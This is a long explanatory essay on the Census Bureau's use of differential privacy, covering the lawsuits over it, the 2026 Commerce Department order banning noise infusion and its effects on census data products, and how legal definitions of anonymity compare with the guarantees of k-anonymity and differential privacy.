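The first pair of figures exaggerates the problem. A single count published once with an epsilon of 1 would typically be wrong by about one person. Errors reach the hundreds only if the agency divides that epsilon among a year of weekly tables, as if each patient could affect all of them. Few people catch COVID-19 more than once or twice a year, so the agency could use a much larger share of that epsilon for each week's count of new cases.

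Bambauer also criticized the bureau's evidence. In its simulated attack on the 2010 data, 62% of the 138 million apparent matches were wrong, and an outsider would not have known which ones. She cited the bureau's January 2020 presentation, in which the same attack produced about 25 million correct matches on data protected by differential privacy with an epsilon of 16, compared with 52 million on the swapped data. She called the advantage of differential privacy modest. Both points are good replies to the headline figures, but they are weaker for people who stand out on their block, because the bureau's later paper found that the attacker was nearly always right about them with the swapped data. At least for this group, that paper is also evidence against her claim that the older methods were better for both privacy and accuracy.

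Her reading of the confidentiality law has held up better. She argues that if the law forbade any publication with a hypothetical chance of identifying someone, it would also forbid differential privacy with any epsilon above zero.

### What the Alabama judges decided

On June 29, 2021, three federal judges refused to stop the bureau, without deciding whether the method was lawful. They held that the statute Alabama relied on lets residents, members of Congress and either house of Congress sue, but not states. Aderholt and the two voters could use the statute, but they could not yet show an injury because the bureau had not released the data. The plaintiffs also challenged the procedure by which the bureau had adopted the method, but they had waited 42 months after the first announcement, which was too long for an emergency order. Alabama later dropped the case.

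The judges spent about two pages on how the method works. They described epsilon as a dial between privacy and accuracy and explained that a few figures would stay exact. They observed that the two sides had "contrasting views of exactly what differential privacy does" but did not try to resolve the disagreement. They also did not ask what protection the chosen epsilon gave, although the bureau had notified them of the choice three weeks earlier.

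The judges examined one claim about the method's effects, that its noise could dilute a rural resident's vote. They pointed out that the noise might strengthen that vote instead, because Alabama's own expert had found that small populations tended to grow in the test data.

### The Florida lawsuit

In September 2025, America First Legal, a conservative group co-founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued in Florida on behalf of two Republican youth organisations and their presidents. Representative Byron Donalds joined the case later. The plaintiffs challenged both differential privacy and imputation, which means filling gaps in the count by statistical inference. On imputation, they objected in particular to the bureau's estimates of how many people lived in nursing homes and dormitories that had not reported a number.

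The plaintiffs alleged that these methods caused Florida's undercount and cost it two seats. Imputation affects state totals, so in principle it could change a state's share of seats. Differential privacy could not change that share, for the same reason it could not have caused the errors in Banks's letter. The plaintiffs also alleged that differential privacy led to undercounts in rural areas and overcounts in cities, but the known bias is in the opposite direction.

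On February 3, 2026, three judges in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* because the plaintiffs had sued too late, so the court did not test the claims about the method. The plaintiffs had four years to sue. The bureau released the state totals on April 26, 2021 and the redistricting data on August 12, 2021. The plaintiffs filed on September 15, 2025, about five weeks late even counting from the second release.

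The judges assumed that the two methods had caused the undercount, and explained in a footnote that they were not deciding whether this was true. They reasoned that, on this assumption, the bureau must have used both methods by April 2021, when it released "its counts that had used those methods". Making such an assumption is normal at this stage of a case, but a reader who misses the footnote could believe that the bureau had added noise to the state totals. The judges describe the method as small random additions and subtractions, and do not discuss epsilon.

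The plaintiffs filed a new complaint two weeks later, attacking "statistical methods" in general. The judges read it as a challenge to imputation and dismissed it on July 7, 2026, this time for good. They found no plausible connection between the method and the injury because the bureau had imputed 3.6% of Florida's population and 3.4% of the nation's, so removing the imputed people would leave Florida further behind. This was the closest any judge in either case came to checking a claimed effect with numbers, though the comparison concerned imputation, not differential privacy.

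The judges also doubted that a court could still provide a remedy. The plaintiffs wanted the bureau to find 18.8 million people it had missed in 2020, and the country had since held two elections using the old figures. They also said the claim was too late in any case. Judge Steven Merryday dissented, calling the result "a legal and temporal trap".

America First Legal's *Jurisdictional Statement*, filed on August 6, 2026, asks the Supreme Court to hear the appeal or reverse the decision immediately. The questions it raises are whether the plaintiffs have standing, meaning an injury that a court can remedy, and whether they had six years to sue instead of four. The lawyers respond to the judges' percentages by arguing that they want the missing Floridians counted, not the imputed ones removed. They also point out that the Alabama judges had found a similar challenge premature six weeks before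 the redistricting data came out, while the Florida judges ruled that the time limit began running no later than the day of that release. The statement's argument never mentions differential privacy. The statement is the latest filing listed in Loyola Law School's record of the case, *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*.

### What the method's defenders got wrong

Supporters have made mistakes too, usually by leaving out numbers. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* says that noise lets the bureau publish detailed estimates "without worry that data users could reidentify individuals or households". That amounts to calling the data anonymous, which differential privacy does not guarantee at any epsilon above zero. The article also says that the method achieves "a guaranteed level of privacy",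 but does not give the level. It reports that outsiders could have re-identified 52 million people in the 2010 census, but omits the 86 million wrong matches that came with them.

Banks describes the protection in almost the same terms, writing that the noise is there "to make it impossible to guess individual residents' identities". Both descriptions overstate what the theorem guarantees. Supporters conclude that absolute protection is worth some error, while opponents can reasonably ask why a stranger can still guess a neighbour's race. Bambauer called the guarantees "deceptive" partly because such wording promises more than the mathematics provides.

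Defenders also tend to present the change as a technical improvement. Jarosz and colleagues write that the bureau "upgraded their methods to keep pace with new digital risks". The risk was partly a scientific finding, but science did not determine how much accuracy to give up for protection. Alabama quoted a 2018 paper co-written by the bureau's chief scientist, John Abowd, which described setting epsilon as "a policy question, not a technical one". A committee of bureau officials chose the value.

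Jarosz and colleagues add that the public had opportunities to comment, beginning with a notice in July 2018. According to Alabama, the bureau published that notice after announcing its decision, and in it asked how people used census data but did not mention differential privacy. Later consultations changed the epsilon, but by then the bureau had already chosen the method.

### Mistake or motive?

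The Georgetown article argues that the technical complaints are "really secondary" to a belief that the census counts the wrong people. Its best evidence is an explainer by the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by Russell Vought, who now directs the White House budget office. The explainer says that even if the census asks about citizenship, it will be "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" while the bureau uses differential privacy.

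Apart from the word "impossible", this is a fair description of the protection. The noise is meant to limit what anyone can learn from the published tables about one person's answers, which would include citizenship. Banks misunderstands what the method does to state totals. The Center's explainer describes the method's purpose correctly and objects to it.

The objection also applies to other methods, because the confidentiality law covers whichever one the bureau uses. Abandoning the noise would not make it legal to publish an individual's status. The explainer's sentence may refer to something milder, such as the number of noncitizens in each neighbourhood. Noise would blur that number in a single block, but matter much less in a city or county. Georgetown takes the sentence literally and concludes that one goal is to help identify noncitizens. The wording supports this reading, but one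 sentence is weak evidence of a plan. The Center's broader aim is clearer from a separate strategy document, which proposes republishing the 2020 results without differential privacy and without noncitizens.

Motive does not explain all of the opposition. Democratic leaders of California's legislature warned the White House in February 2021 that the noise would undercut the Voting Rights Act. Officials in Utah, Washington, Maine, Virginia and Colorado also wrote to the government with concerns, and the National Redistricting Foundation warned about inaccurate counts of minority communities. These critics disagree about a great deal, including immigration, but they all draw or defend electoral districts and, like Alabama, wanted accurate figures for small areas.

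It is harder to tell whether the errors in the Banks letter were honest. Several look like honest confusion, such as the mix-up of blocks and districts, which doesn't help his argument. The claim about seats does help, because falsely linking the noise to state totals lets him present a privacy method as the reason the other party holds more seats. Without that link, he would only have a complaint about district boundaries. He had access to the correct information, both in the memorandum he cites and in Alabama's complaint, which had listed the invariants four years earlier. That shows carelessness at least, but it does not show that he knew the claim was false.

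He also asks the department to ensure that differential privacy "is not used to mask citizenship data". That request does not depend on the letter's errors about seats, blocks and dates.

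## What did the 2026 ban on statistical noise change, and does it deliver accuracy?

Eight months after Senator Banks wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, the Commerce Department banned differential privacy and every other method that it classes as adding noise. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), or Department Administrative Order 216-26, took effect on June 4, 2026, and applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts. The order covers only new products, so it does not give Banks the republished 2020 results he wanted. It does not mention differential privacy, epsilon or the 2020 census.

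### What the order requires

The order defines noise infusion as "modifying a dataset by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries". Suppression means openly redacting values, and coarsening means publishing less detail by rounding, grouping or giving ranges. Under Section 5, coarsening is the preferred method for every product. Suppression is a last resort, for use where a law forbids coarsening or where coarsening would largely destroy a product's accuracy or usefulness. Noise infusion "shall not be used for any statistical product".

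The rest of the section makes accurate and objective information the department's primary objective and commits it to balancing accuracy, confidentiality, objectivity and relevance for each product. Section 6 requires the two agencies to evaluate the laws that apply to each product before publishing it. The flat ban fits poorly with these provisions because no evaluation can lead the agencies to use noise.

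The order does not define accuracy or give a reason for the ban, though officials gave reasons later. In *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, an NPR report published by Michigan Public, the department's spokesperson Kristen Eichamer blames "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" for undermining confidence in its products. NPR asked her for examples and got no answer. On August 2 the bureau's leaders told a conference of statisticians in Boston that noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain to users. Working from their notes of the session, Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that the officials offered anecdotes but no research to support this.

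A clause in the ban leaves all other law in force, including Title 13, the census confidentiality statute. George Cook, the bureau's acting director, told the conference that the bureau still reads Title 13 as forbidding any publication that would let someone re-identify respondents, including by reconstruction. The department therefore can't give up confidentiality to gain accuracy, and without noise the bureau has to publish less detail to keep the same protection.

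In principle, the same clause could allow noise again if a law required the bureau to publish a table that it could not protect in any other way. The block-level data that states use for redistricting are the most likely candidate. But the bureau plans to rely "solely on coarsening and suppression".

### What counts as noise?

The definition left the bureau's statisticians to decide which methods it covered. Swapping moves real records between places without adding random values, so a reader could take the order to permit it. Statisticians also use randomness for many purposes besides privacy. The American Community Survey (ACS), which estimates incomes, commuting, housing costs and much else every year, questions only a sample of households, so chance affects all its results. The bureau fills gaps in the answers by imputation. The privacy researcher who blogs as Ted points out in *Banning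 noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that sampling and imputation both add noise in the technical sense.

The Disclosure Review Board, an internal committee that clears the bureau's official releases, settled most of these questions in guidance dated July 31, 2026. The fullest account is by Nick Hart, who attended the Boston session and heads the Data Foundation, a nonprofit that works on government data (Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*).

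| Method | Status under the order |
|---|---|
| Differential privacy and other random changes to figures | Banned |
| Swapping | Banned |
| Synthetic data as the final protection for a published product, such as artificial values for sensitive answers in the ACS | Banned |
| Synthetic data for imputation, small-area models, simulation or testing code | Allowed |
| Publishing from a random subsample | Allowed |
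| Probabilistic rounding | Allowed with approval product by product, but not for the 2030 census |
| Ordinary rounding, grouping and ranges | Allowed and preferred |
| Suppression | Allowed as a last resort |

Michael Lachanski, the bureau's deputy director for data, defended the decision on swapping by noting that researchers and the bureau itself had long classed it as a kind of noise. That is true, but the decision also removes the older method that critics of differential privacy, such as Alabama and Bambauer, had defended.

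The treatment of probabilistic rounding is harder to justify. If an agency rounds to multiples of five, ordinary rounding turns a true count of 17 into 15. Probabilistic rounding gives 15 with 60% probability and 20 with 40% probability, so the average over many such counts is right. Each published figure is then off by a random amount, here −2 or +3. According to Jarosz and colleagues, the bureau allows random methods if they leave the underlying records intact. The 2020 method added noise to counts, not records, so it would pass that test too.

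Probabilistic rounding also lacks the guarantee that the banned method had. A true count of 15 always appears as 15, while a true count of 16 appears as 20 one time in five, so anyone who sees a 20 knows the true count is not 15. Differential privacy with a delta of zero never allows a result that is possible with one person's record but impossible without it.

The ban is also limited to official publications. Bureau employees may still present noisy figures in a working paper or at a conference if they add a disclaimer that the views are their own.

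### What happened to the data

The effects vary widely by product. The table draws on the notes of Jarosz and colleagues and on the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, published August 17.

| Product | Effect of the order | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| ACS one-year estimates | New methods, starting with the 2025 data | Released October 29, 2026, instead of early September |
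| ACS five-year estimates | Years protected by banned methods drop out one at a time | 2021–2025 file expected in January 2027 |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators and related job data | Noise continues for now | Until 12 states revise their data agreements |
| County Business Patterns | Noise ends, and the bureau is exploring alternatives | Undecided |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Returns to suppression | No date given |
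| Most other economic indicators | Little change, since the bureau already protects them by suppression | None needed |
| 2030 census | New protection for every table | Demonstration data in mid-2027, decisions in 2028 |

BEA moved faster than the bureau. Its June 10 release on foreign investment, six days after the order, already left noise out.

On August 4 the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it could not yet give a date for the one-year ACS estimates because it was still assessing the order. The bureau released them on October 29, six to eight weeks later than in recent years. *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), by the Connecticut data organisation CTData, compared a sample of tables with small counts against the releases for 2021 to 2024 and found no conclusive evidence that the bureau was publishing less.

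This is evidence against the gloomiest forecasts, such as Ted's prediction that future releases would be either useless compared with past ones or "incredibly unsafe". But it is an easy test, because the one-year estimates cover only places with at least 65,000 residents, or 20,000 for a few tables, where grouping does little harm to the data. Comparing tables also can't show whether the people in them are as well protected as before.

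The five-year estimates will be a harder test, because they cover every place, however small. In *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (Quinterno, 2026), the coordinator of North Carolina's data centre notes that 59% of the state's municipalities have no more than 2,500 residents. The bureau normally publishes these estimates in December, but on December 4 it gave January 2027 as its target (Census Bureau, 2026). Only the 2025 data in that file fall under the order, and the other four years were protected by the older methods. The first file with only compliant years will cover 2025 to 2029, so users will have to work with a changing mixture of old and new methods for several years.

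The Quarterly Workforce Indicators track jobs and hiring by place and industry. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* reports that, in the Census Bureau's own simulation, the bureau could release only 10% of the currently published data without noise. That loss has not happened because the indicators rely on state unemployment insurance records, and 12 states' agreements with the bureau require noise. The bureau treats the indicators and related products as one, so it will keep adding noise to all of them, despite the order, until the states agree to change those terms.

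Old noise also remains in other products. The annual population estimates start from the 2020 census, and the bureau may keep using internal files that already contain noise as long as it adds no more. The banned methods will therefore affect new figures for years.

The 2030 census faces the largest change, because the bureau had planned it around noise. Officials in Boston warned that the last redistricting file without noise, from 1980, had less detail on race, no count of the voting-age population and block-level figures only in some areas. John Abowd, who led the adoption of the 2020 method, told NPR, "I'm pretty sure most would," when asked whether political mapmakers might find coarsened data unusable. He was defending his own work, but his forecast fits the bureau's finding that the 1980 rules could have removed most of the block-level redistricting tables in 2010.

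Accounts of the Boston session differ on how much data will disappear. Hart writes that the bureau is not discontinuing any product. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), working from attendees' notes, reports that the bureau would pull entire data sets. Hart is probably right, because Jarosz and colleagues, who attended and oppose the order, mention only reduced detail and availability in their summary, and no cancelled products. Still, a product can survive in name after losing most of its tables. The Talking Points Memo article also wrongly reports that the order bans "disclosure avoidance", when the order requires disclosure avoidance and bans one category of it.

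### Are exact totals safe?

Putting coarsening first makes sense only if grouping people or firms together usually hides them. In the open letter *An American privacy emergency*, seven researchers, including Abowd and Cynthia Dwork, a co-inventor of differential privacy, show how that can fail. They build on Nathan Goldschlag's example about County Business Patterns, which counts businesses and their workers by industry and place.

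A county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The northern brewery and the southern bottler are publicly owned companies. The letter gives no numbers, so suppose that the firms have these employees:

| | Brewery | Bottler | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| South | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Published total | 21 | 9 | |

The agency must not reveal any single firm's figure, so it publishes only totals by town, by industry, and for the two publicly owned firms, which have 16 workers between them. Every total is exact and covers two firms. An outsider who knows none of the individual figures can still work them all out. Let *n* be the number of workers at the northern brewery.

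1. Brewing employs 21 people, so the southern brewery has 21 − *n*.
2. The southern town has 13 workers, so its bottler has 13 − (21 − *n*), which is *n* − 8.
3. The publicly owned firms have 16 workers, so *n* + (*n* − 8) = 16, and *n* is 12.

Subtraction then gives the number of workers at each of the other three firms. Without the ownership total, any value of *n* from 9 to 16 would fit, assuming each firm has at least one worker, so one more harmless-looking table cuts eight possibilities to one. The owner of the northern brewery wouldn't need the ownership total, since she could subtract her own 12 workers from the town's 17 and work out the rest from there.

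Coarsening can protect firms if the agency gives up enough detail and checks all its tables together, including those from earlier years, so Dwork and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it "can't be fixed". In the example, the agency could withhold the ownership total. It could also round every total to the nearest five, publishing 15, 15, 20, 10 and 15. Readers could then tell only that the northern brewery has between 7 and 13 workers. The example shows only that a total isn't safe just because it covers more than one firm.

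Differential privacy makes this checking manageable, since an agency that has used 3 of an epsilon budget of 5 knows it has 2 left, whatever tables it publishes next. Coarsening has no comparable running total. According to Hart, the bureau has yet to say what method will replace formal privacy accounting.

### Exact about what?

A figure published without noise or rounding matches what the bureau collected. This is a gain, especially in small places, where the errors of 2020 were proportionally largest. Cook called the order's intent a "fairly blunt statement" that the bureau will publish more or less what it collects.

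Rounding doesn't fit that description. In the brewery example it turned 17 into 15 and 13 into 15, and such errors can add up. Suppose 100 villages each have two residents of some ethnic group. Rounding to the nearest five gives zero in every village, so a researcher who adds them up gets zero instead of 200. If the agency had instead added random noise with a typical error of two to each count, the errors would mostly cancel and the sum would typically be off by about 20. This holds only if the agency leaves negative counts alone, and the final steps of the 2020 program changed them. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), by the Association of Public Data Users, states that rounding is often less accurate than newer methods.

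Grouping causes a different problem. APDU warns that school planners who need the number of children of each age may get only five-year or ten-year bands. Suppose a county has 70 five-year-olds, 80 six-year-olds, 88 seven-year-olds, 96 eight-year-olds and 106 nine-year-olds. The bureau publishes an exact total of 440 for ages five to nine. A planner who divides that by five expects 88 children to start school, which is 18 too many. Noisy figures for each age, with a typical error of five, would have given her a better estimate, even though all of them would probably have been wrong.

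The order makes individual figures match the bureau's files more closely, but it makes the published data less accurate for some questions. It does not change the errors in those files from sampling and miscounting.

### The case for the order

The order's critics accept part of its premise. APDU calls prioritising accuracy "a legitimate policy choice". Title 13 requires confidentiality but doesn't prescribe noise, so a government may choose to publish fewer figures rather than alter them.

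The best argument for singling out noise is that readers cannot see it. A blank cell is an obvious gap, and a reader who sees 15 and knows that the agency rounds to the nearest five can be sure that the true figure is between 13 and 17. A noisy figure looks like any other number. In a comment on the open letter, Simon Kissane gives the example of Kiryas Joel, a New York village where nearly everyone is a Hasidic Jew. The 2020 census reports 17 Native Americans there, and a reader of the table cannot tell whether they are residents, mistakes on the form or products of the noise. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist whose blog carried the letter, replied that absurd-looking results are a real downside of differential privacy and that its supporters could explain it better.

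Specialists can do more, because the bureau has published the size of the noise it used and many of the raw noisy counts. Few town clerks will work through those files. Coarsened figures are easier for ordinary readers to interpret, but their certainty also helps attackers. As Ted explains, the equations in a reconstruction attack are far easier to solve when every number is known to be right.

Hart also objected to how the old system chose epsilon, which sets how much disclosure risk the public must accept in return for better figures. Mathematics can't settle that choice, and from the floor in Boston he called it one of the "masked decisions" that pass for technical matters. His criticism is a little unfair, since the 2018 paper that Alabama quoted had already made the same point, but he is right that no elected official had to defend the choice of 17.14 for epsilon.

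Michael Hawes, the bureau statistician who chaired the session, agreed that finding the balance is "inherently a policy decision". Several people in the audience replied that the order dictates methods and doesn't set a balance. They had a point, because the department could have told the bureau to publish every town's population exactly, or set a maximum acceptable error for counties, and let the statisticians work out how best to do it. Instead it chose the methods and left the acceptable level of risk to case-by-case assessments inside the bureau. By Hart's own distinction, politicians made the technical decision and left much of the policy decision to the staff.

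### The COUNT Act

Nine months earlier, on September 4, 2025, Representative August Pfluger of Texas had introduced a narrower ban in the U.S. House of Representatives, the COUNT Act (*H.R. 5156*, 2025). It would stop the bureau from using differential privacy six months after becoming law, but would still allow swapping and other kinds of noise.

The bill also requires the bureau's director to publish guidance on how the privacy of individual responses "will be guaranteed" without differential privacy. If "guaranteed" is meant mathematically, the bill requires a guarantee while removing the method that provided one. Swapping might have replaced it, since researchers have proved a formal guarantee for a closely related method, but the June order banned swapping too. If "guaranteed" means a promise backed by penalties for disclosure, Title 13 already provides that, and the guidance could only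 repeat it.

The rest of the bill is about citizenship. Its stated policy is to develop complete and accurate data on the number of citizens, noncitizens and people in the country illegally. It calls for a citizenship question on the 2030 census and for government records that could establish the status of "100 percent of the population". Noise would barely affect the national totals this policy requires.

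### Misunderstanding or choice?

Much of the harm follows from a deliberate choice. If the bureau keeps its standard of confidentiality and puts accuracy first, the data on small towns, reservations and minority groups will lose detail. The officials carrying out the order know this. "There will be consequences," Hawes told the audience. "That's unavoidable." Opponents can call the choice a bad one, but it does not rest on a mathematical mistake. The decision also delayed the ACS figures, because the order took effect before the bureau had worked out how to comply.

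Other losses are harder to defend as a choice. In cases like the example of the schoolchildren, noise would have given a more accurate and more detailed table with the same protection, so no preference among accuracy, detail and confidentiality favours the ban. The only remaining justification is that people trust figures less when they know an agency has altered them at random. That may be true, and research could test it, but the department has so far published no evidence for it.

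Some official statements suggest confusion about what coarsening does. Dwork and colleagues quote a Commerce Department claim that the change in method "provides the public with more essential economic information". The order itself defines coarsening as "reducing the level of detail or specificity of published statistics". The public can get less information that is exact or more that is approximate, but a rule that only removes methods cannot by itself produce more information.

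It is less clear who was confused. The bureau's staff, who had published the reconstruction research, were not. The Under Secretary for Economic Affairs, whose office developed the order and could best have explained it, did not attend the Boston session. Dwork and colleagues attribute the order to political interest, and point to the campaign against differential privacy by groups close to the administration. Ted guesses, more charitably, that differential privacy made an unwelcome trade-off impossible to ignore, and that banning it was a way to pretend the trade-off did not exist. Both explanations could be true, but the order's text does not strongly support either.

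Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked plans for the 2030 census present the ban on noise as a reason to drop the questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. The order does not require this, because it restricts only how the bureau publishes answers. The bureau could still ask the questions and suppress any table it could not protect.

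## Does "anonymous" in law mean what the mathematics proves?

The census law does not define "identify", so the Census Bureau had to decide what the word covered. Hospitals, companies and researchers have the same problem with "anonymous". The definition matters in the European Union because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) explain in *Anonymization*, a review of the field, that without consent an organisation can keep such data indefinitely, use them for any purpose and share them with anyone.

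### A list or a judgement

Under the Safe Harbor rule of HIPAA, the 1996 American health insurance law, a hospital may share patient records freely once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier. They include names, phone numbers, Social Security numbers, full-face photographs, dates more precise than a year, and most places smaller than a state. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains. If it wants to keep more detail, it can instead share the records if an expert determines that the risk of identification is very small.

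Anyone can check whether a hospital has removed the 18 listed identifiers, but removing them does not guarantee that patients cannot be identified. A record could give a patient's state, sex, year of birth and 30 diagnoses, each with its year, without containing any of those identifiers. That combination may fit only one person in the state, and a relative might recognise it.

The GDPR's test for anonymity is based on the outcome. Under Recital 26, an explanatory note, the test takes into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out", to identify a person. The EU's highest court has since explained that a means does not count if the likelihood of identification is insignificant in practice, for example because identification is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or is forbidden by law. According to *A guide to sharing open healthcare data*, the lack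 of a concrete list has led EU countries to take inconsistent views of anonymisation.

Singling out is the only example in the recital, and the GDPR does not define it. The draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, illustrate it with a street camera (EDPB, 2026). Many people on camera are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both. That combination identifies the person even though nobody watching knows their name.

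### k-anonymity

In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in a medical insurance dataset that contained no names. She matched his date of birth, sex and postal code to the public voter roll. Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati then introduced *k*-anonymity to block such matching. A table is *k*-anonymous if every record is identical to at least *k* − 1 others on the attributes an outsider might know. Data holders achieve this by making values less precise or deleting them.

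The table below has a *k* of 2. It adapts an example from *What a Hybrid Legal-Technical Analysis Teaches Us About Privacy Regulation* (Altman, Cohen and colleagues, 2021).

| Original ZIP code, age and sex | Published ZIP code, age and sex | Disease, published unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 23456, 55, F | 23456, any, any | COVID |
| 23456, 42, F | 23456, any, any | COVID |
| 12345, 30, F | 1234\*, 30s, any | Emphysema |
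| 12346, 33, M | 1234\*, 30s, any | Lung cancer |
| 13144, 45, F | 131\*\*, 40s, any | Heart disease |
| 13155, 42, M | 131\*\*, 40s, any | Hepatitis |

Suppose an outsider knows that Jeanine, who lives in 13144, is in the data. Either of the last two rows could be hers, so the outsider can't tell which disease she has. If she lived in 23456, the outsider would know she had COVID, because both people in that group did. Researchers knew of this weakness long before regulators wrote their guidance.

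That guidance came in 2014 from the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor. Its Opinion 05/2014 assessed each anonymisation technique against three risks: singling out, linking records about the same person, and inferring a person's attributes. A summary table lists whether each risk remains under each technique. For singling out, the entry is "no" for k-anonymity and "may not" for differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result.

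The regulators said that *k*-anonymity groups each person with "at least, k other individuals". The correct number is *k* − 1, but that error is harmless. Their more serious mistake was to treat a property of the published table as protection for the people in the original data. Altman and colleagues show the difference with an absurd method that publishes every record twice. Every row then has an identical partner, so nobody is unique in the published table, even though it contains all the original data.

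The opinion's table listed linking and inference as remaining risks under k-anonymity, so nobody following the opinion could treat k-anonymity alone as enough. But data holders have relied on the technique, including those behind two European intensive-care databases, AmsterdamUMCdb and HiRID.

### How often luck singles someone out

The computer scientists Cohen and Nissim (2019) tested the regulators' conclusion in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*. They began with the obvious definition, that an attacker singles someone out by writing a description that fits exactly one person in the original data. No method can prevent this, because an attacker can write such a description by luck.

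Suppose a dataset contains *n* people drawn at random, and a description fits each of them with probability 1/*n*. The chance that it fits one particular person and none of the others is (1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Any of the *n* people could be the one it fits, so the chance that it fits exactly one person is

$$n \cdot \frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1} = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%.$$

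In a random group of 365 Americans, the description "born on March 15" has about a 37% chance of fitting exactly one person. An attacker can write that description without seeing any data, so it would be unfair to blame the publisher when it singles someone out.

The rarer a description is, the less likely it is to fit exactly one person by chance. Cohen and Nissim imagine an attacker who looks for a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on March 15. If descriptions this rare fit exactly one of the 365 people even 10% of the time, the attacker must have learned something from the published data.

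| Share of the population that fits the description | Chance that it fits exactly one of 365 people by luck |
|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.04% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00004% |

Cohen and Nissim call their refined version predicate singling out. A predicate is a yes-or-no test, such as "was this person born on March 15?" An attacker succeeds by using a method's output to write a predicate that very few people would satisfy but exactly one person in the original data does. A method is secure if no attacker can do this much more often than luck would allow.

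### Why k-anonymity fails and differential privacy passes

A k-anonymous table gives an attacker most of the description needed to single out one person. Altman and colleagues, who include Cohen and Nissim, imagine a table listing 30 dates on which each patient saw a doctor. The dates are blurred into ranges so that patients fall into groups of ten. Everyone in one group made their first visit on January 1, 2017, their second between February 1 and 10, and so on through the thirtieth visit. Ten people in the data fit all 30 ranges, but almost nobody else in the population would.

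The attacker then guesses that the second visit was on February 1. If visits are spread evenly over the ten days, each member of the group has a one in ten chance of fitting. By the same formula as before, there is about a 39% chance that exactly one of the ten fits. The full description is so rare that it would almost never match exactly one person by luck alone, so the table fails the test.

Differential privacy passes because an attacker's description can't depend much on any one person. Suppose the publisher had replaced one person's record with a stranger's. The description would then have nothing to do with the real person, and would fit them with probability *w*, the share of the population that it fits. With the real record in place, differential privacy allows that probability to rise to at most *e* to the epsilon times *w*, plus delta. Adding this up over all *n* people gives

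$$\Pr[\text{the description fits exactly one person}] \le n\,(e^{\varepsilon} w + \delta).$$

For 365 people, a one-in-a-billion description, an epsilon of 1 and a delta of zero, the limit is about one in a million.

The result also depends on epsilon. The Census Bureau set epsilon at 17.14 for its tables of people, and at that value the same formula gives a limit above 100%, which rules out nothing. Cohen and Nissim's theorem still holds at 17.14 because it concerns descriptions so rare that their rarity outweighs any fixed epsilon. Altman and colleagues acknowledge that even an epsilon of 50 passes, although it gives hardly any protection. They also point out that the proof fails if the method protects only single events, such as one doctor's visit, rather than all of a person's data.

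So the regulators were wrong to give an unconditional "no" for k-anonymity. Their "may not" for differential privacy was reasonable, and their opinion warned that adding too little noise was a common mistake.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a method makes data anonymous. A school with 527 students could publish exactly how many of them qualify for advanced physics. That count has 528 possible values, so an attacker who didn't know it could guess it correctly one time in 528. Publishing it can therefore multiply the attacker's chance of singling out a student by at most 528, and for a very rare description that chance stays tiny. But a school that published enough such counts could reveal everything in one student's file, even though each count is safe by itself. Cohen and Nissim therefore recommend using the test to reject methods, and adding other requirements before approving one.

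### Did they formalise the law's concept or replace it?

Cohen and Nissim claim only that passing their test is necessary for anonymisation. A method said to anonymise any data against any attacker must at least work in an easy case, where the records are a random sample and the attacker knows nothing about the people in it. If k-anonymity fails there, regulators cannot justify approving it as a general method.

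A lawyer could reply that the recital mentions singling out as a means of identifying a person, and the attacker in the example of the doctor's visits has not identified anyone. He has a description that probably fits either nobody or several people, and he doesn't know whose it is. The last step was a guess, so he learned nothing about the second visit beyond what the table showed. Gadotti and colleagues make the related point that a successful description may be "unnatural" and involve no meaningful violation of anonymity, and that some of the results assume the attacker knows exactly how common every combination of attributes is.

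The lack of names is not a good defense of k-anonymity, because the regulators themselves had counted records without names as identifying people. One of their opinions cited a study in which four points, each a time and a place, were enough to single out 95% of the people in a dataset without names. The objection about guessing is stronger, but Altman and colleagues have two answers to it.

- If a 37% success rate did not count, a publisher could roll a die and release a randomly chosen real record whenever it showed a five or a six. That method would expose someone a third of the time and still pass.
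- Many k-anonymity programs blur different rows in different ways to keep as much detail as possible. Against these, a stronger attack picks out someone 99% of the time.

The harder objection is that mathematicians prove things about methods, while European law asks whether particular data are anonymous in a particular setting. Gadotti and colleagues give the example of a local election in which a candidate receives no votes. The exact count reveals that the candidate's partner did not vote for them, and publishing it fails differential privacy, as publishing any exact count does, but few people would want to treat election results as personal data.

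Their review follows the law professors Ira Rubinstein and Woodrow Hartzog in calling the two camps formalists and pragmatists. Pragmatists think anonymisation can work only if it accounts for who receives the data and for contracts, access controls and other security. A flexible standard lets regulators consider these factors and respond to new attacks without a change to the statute.

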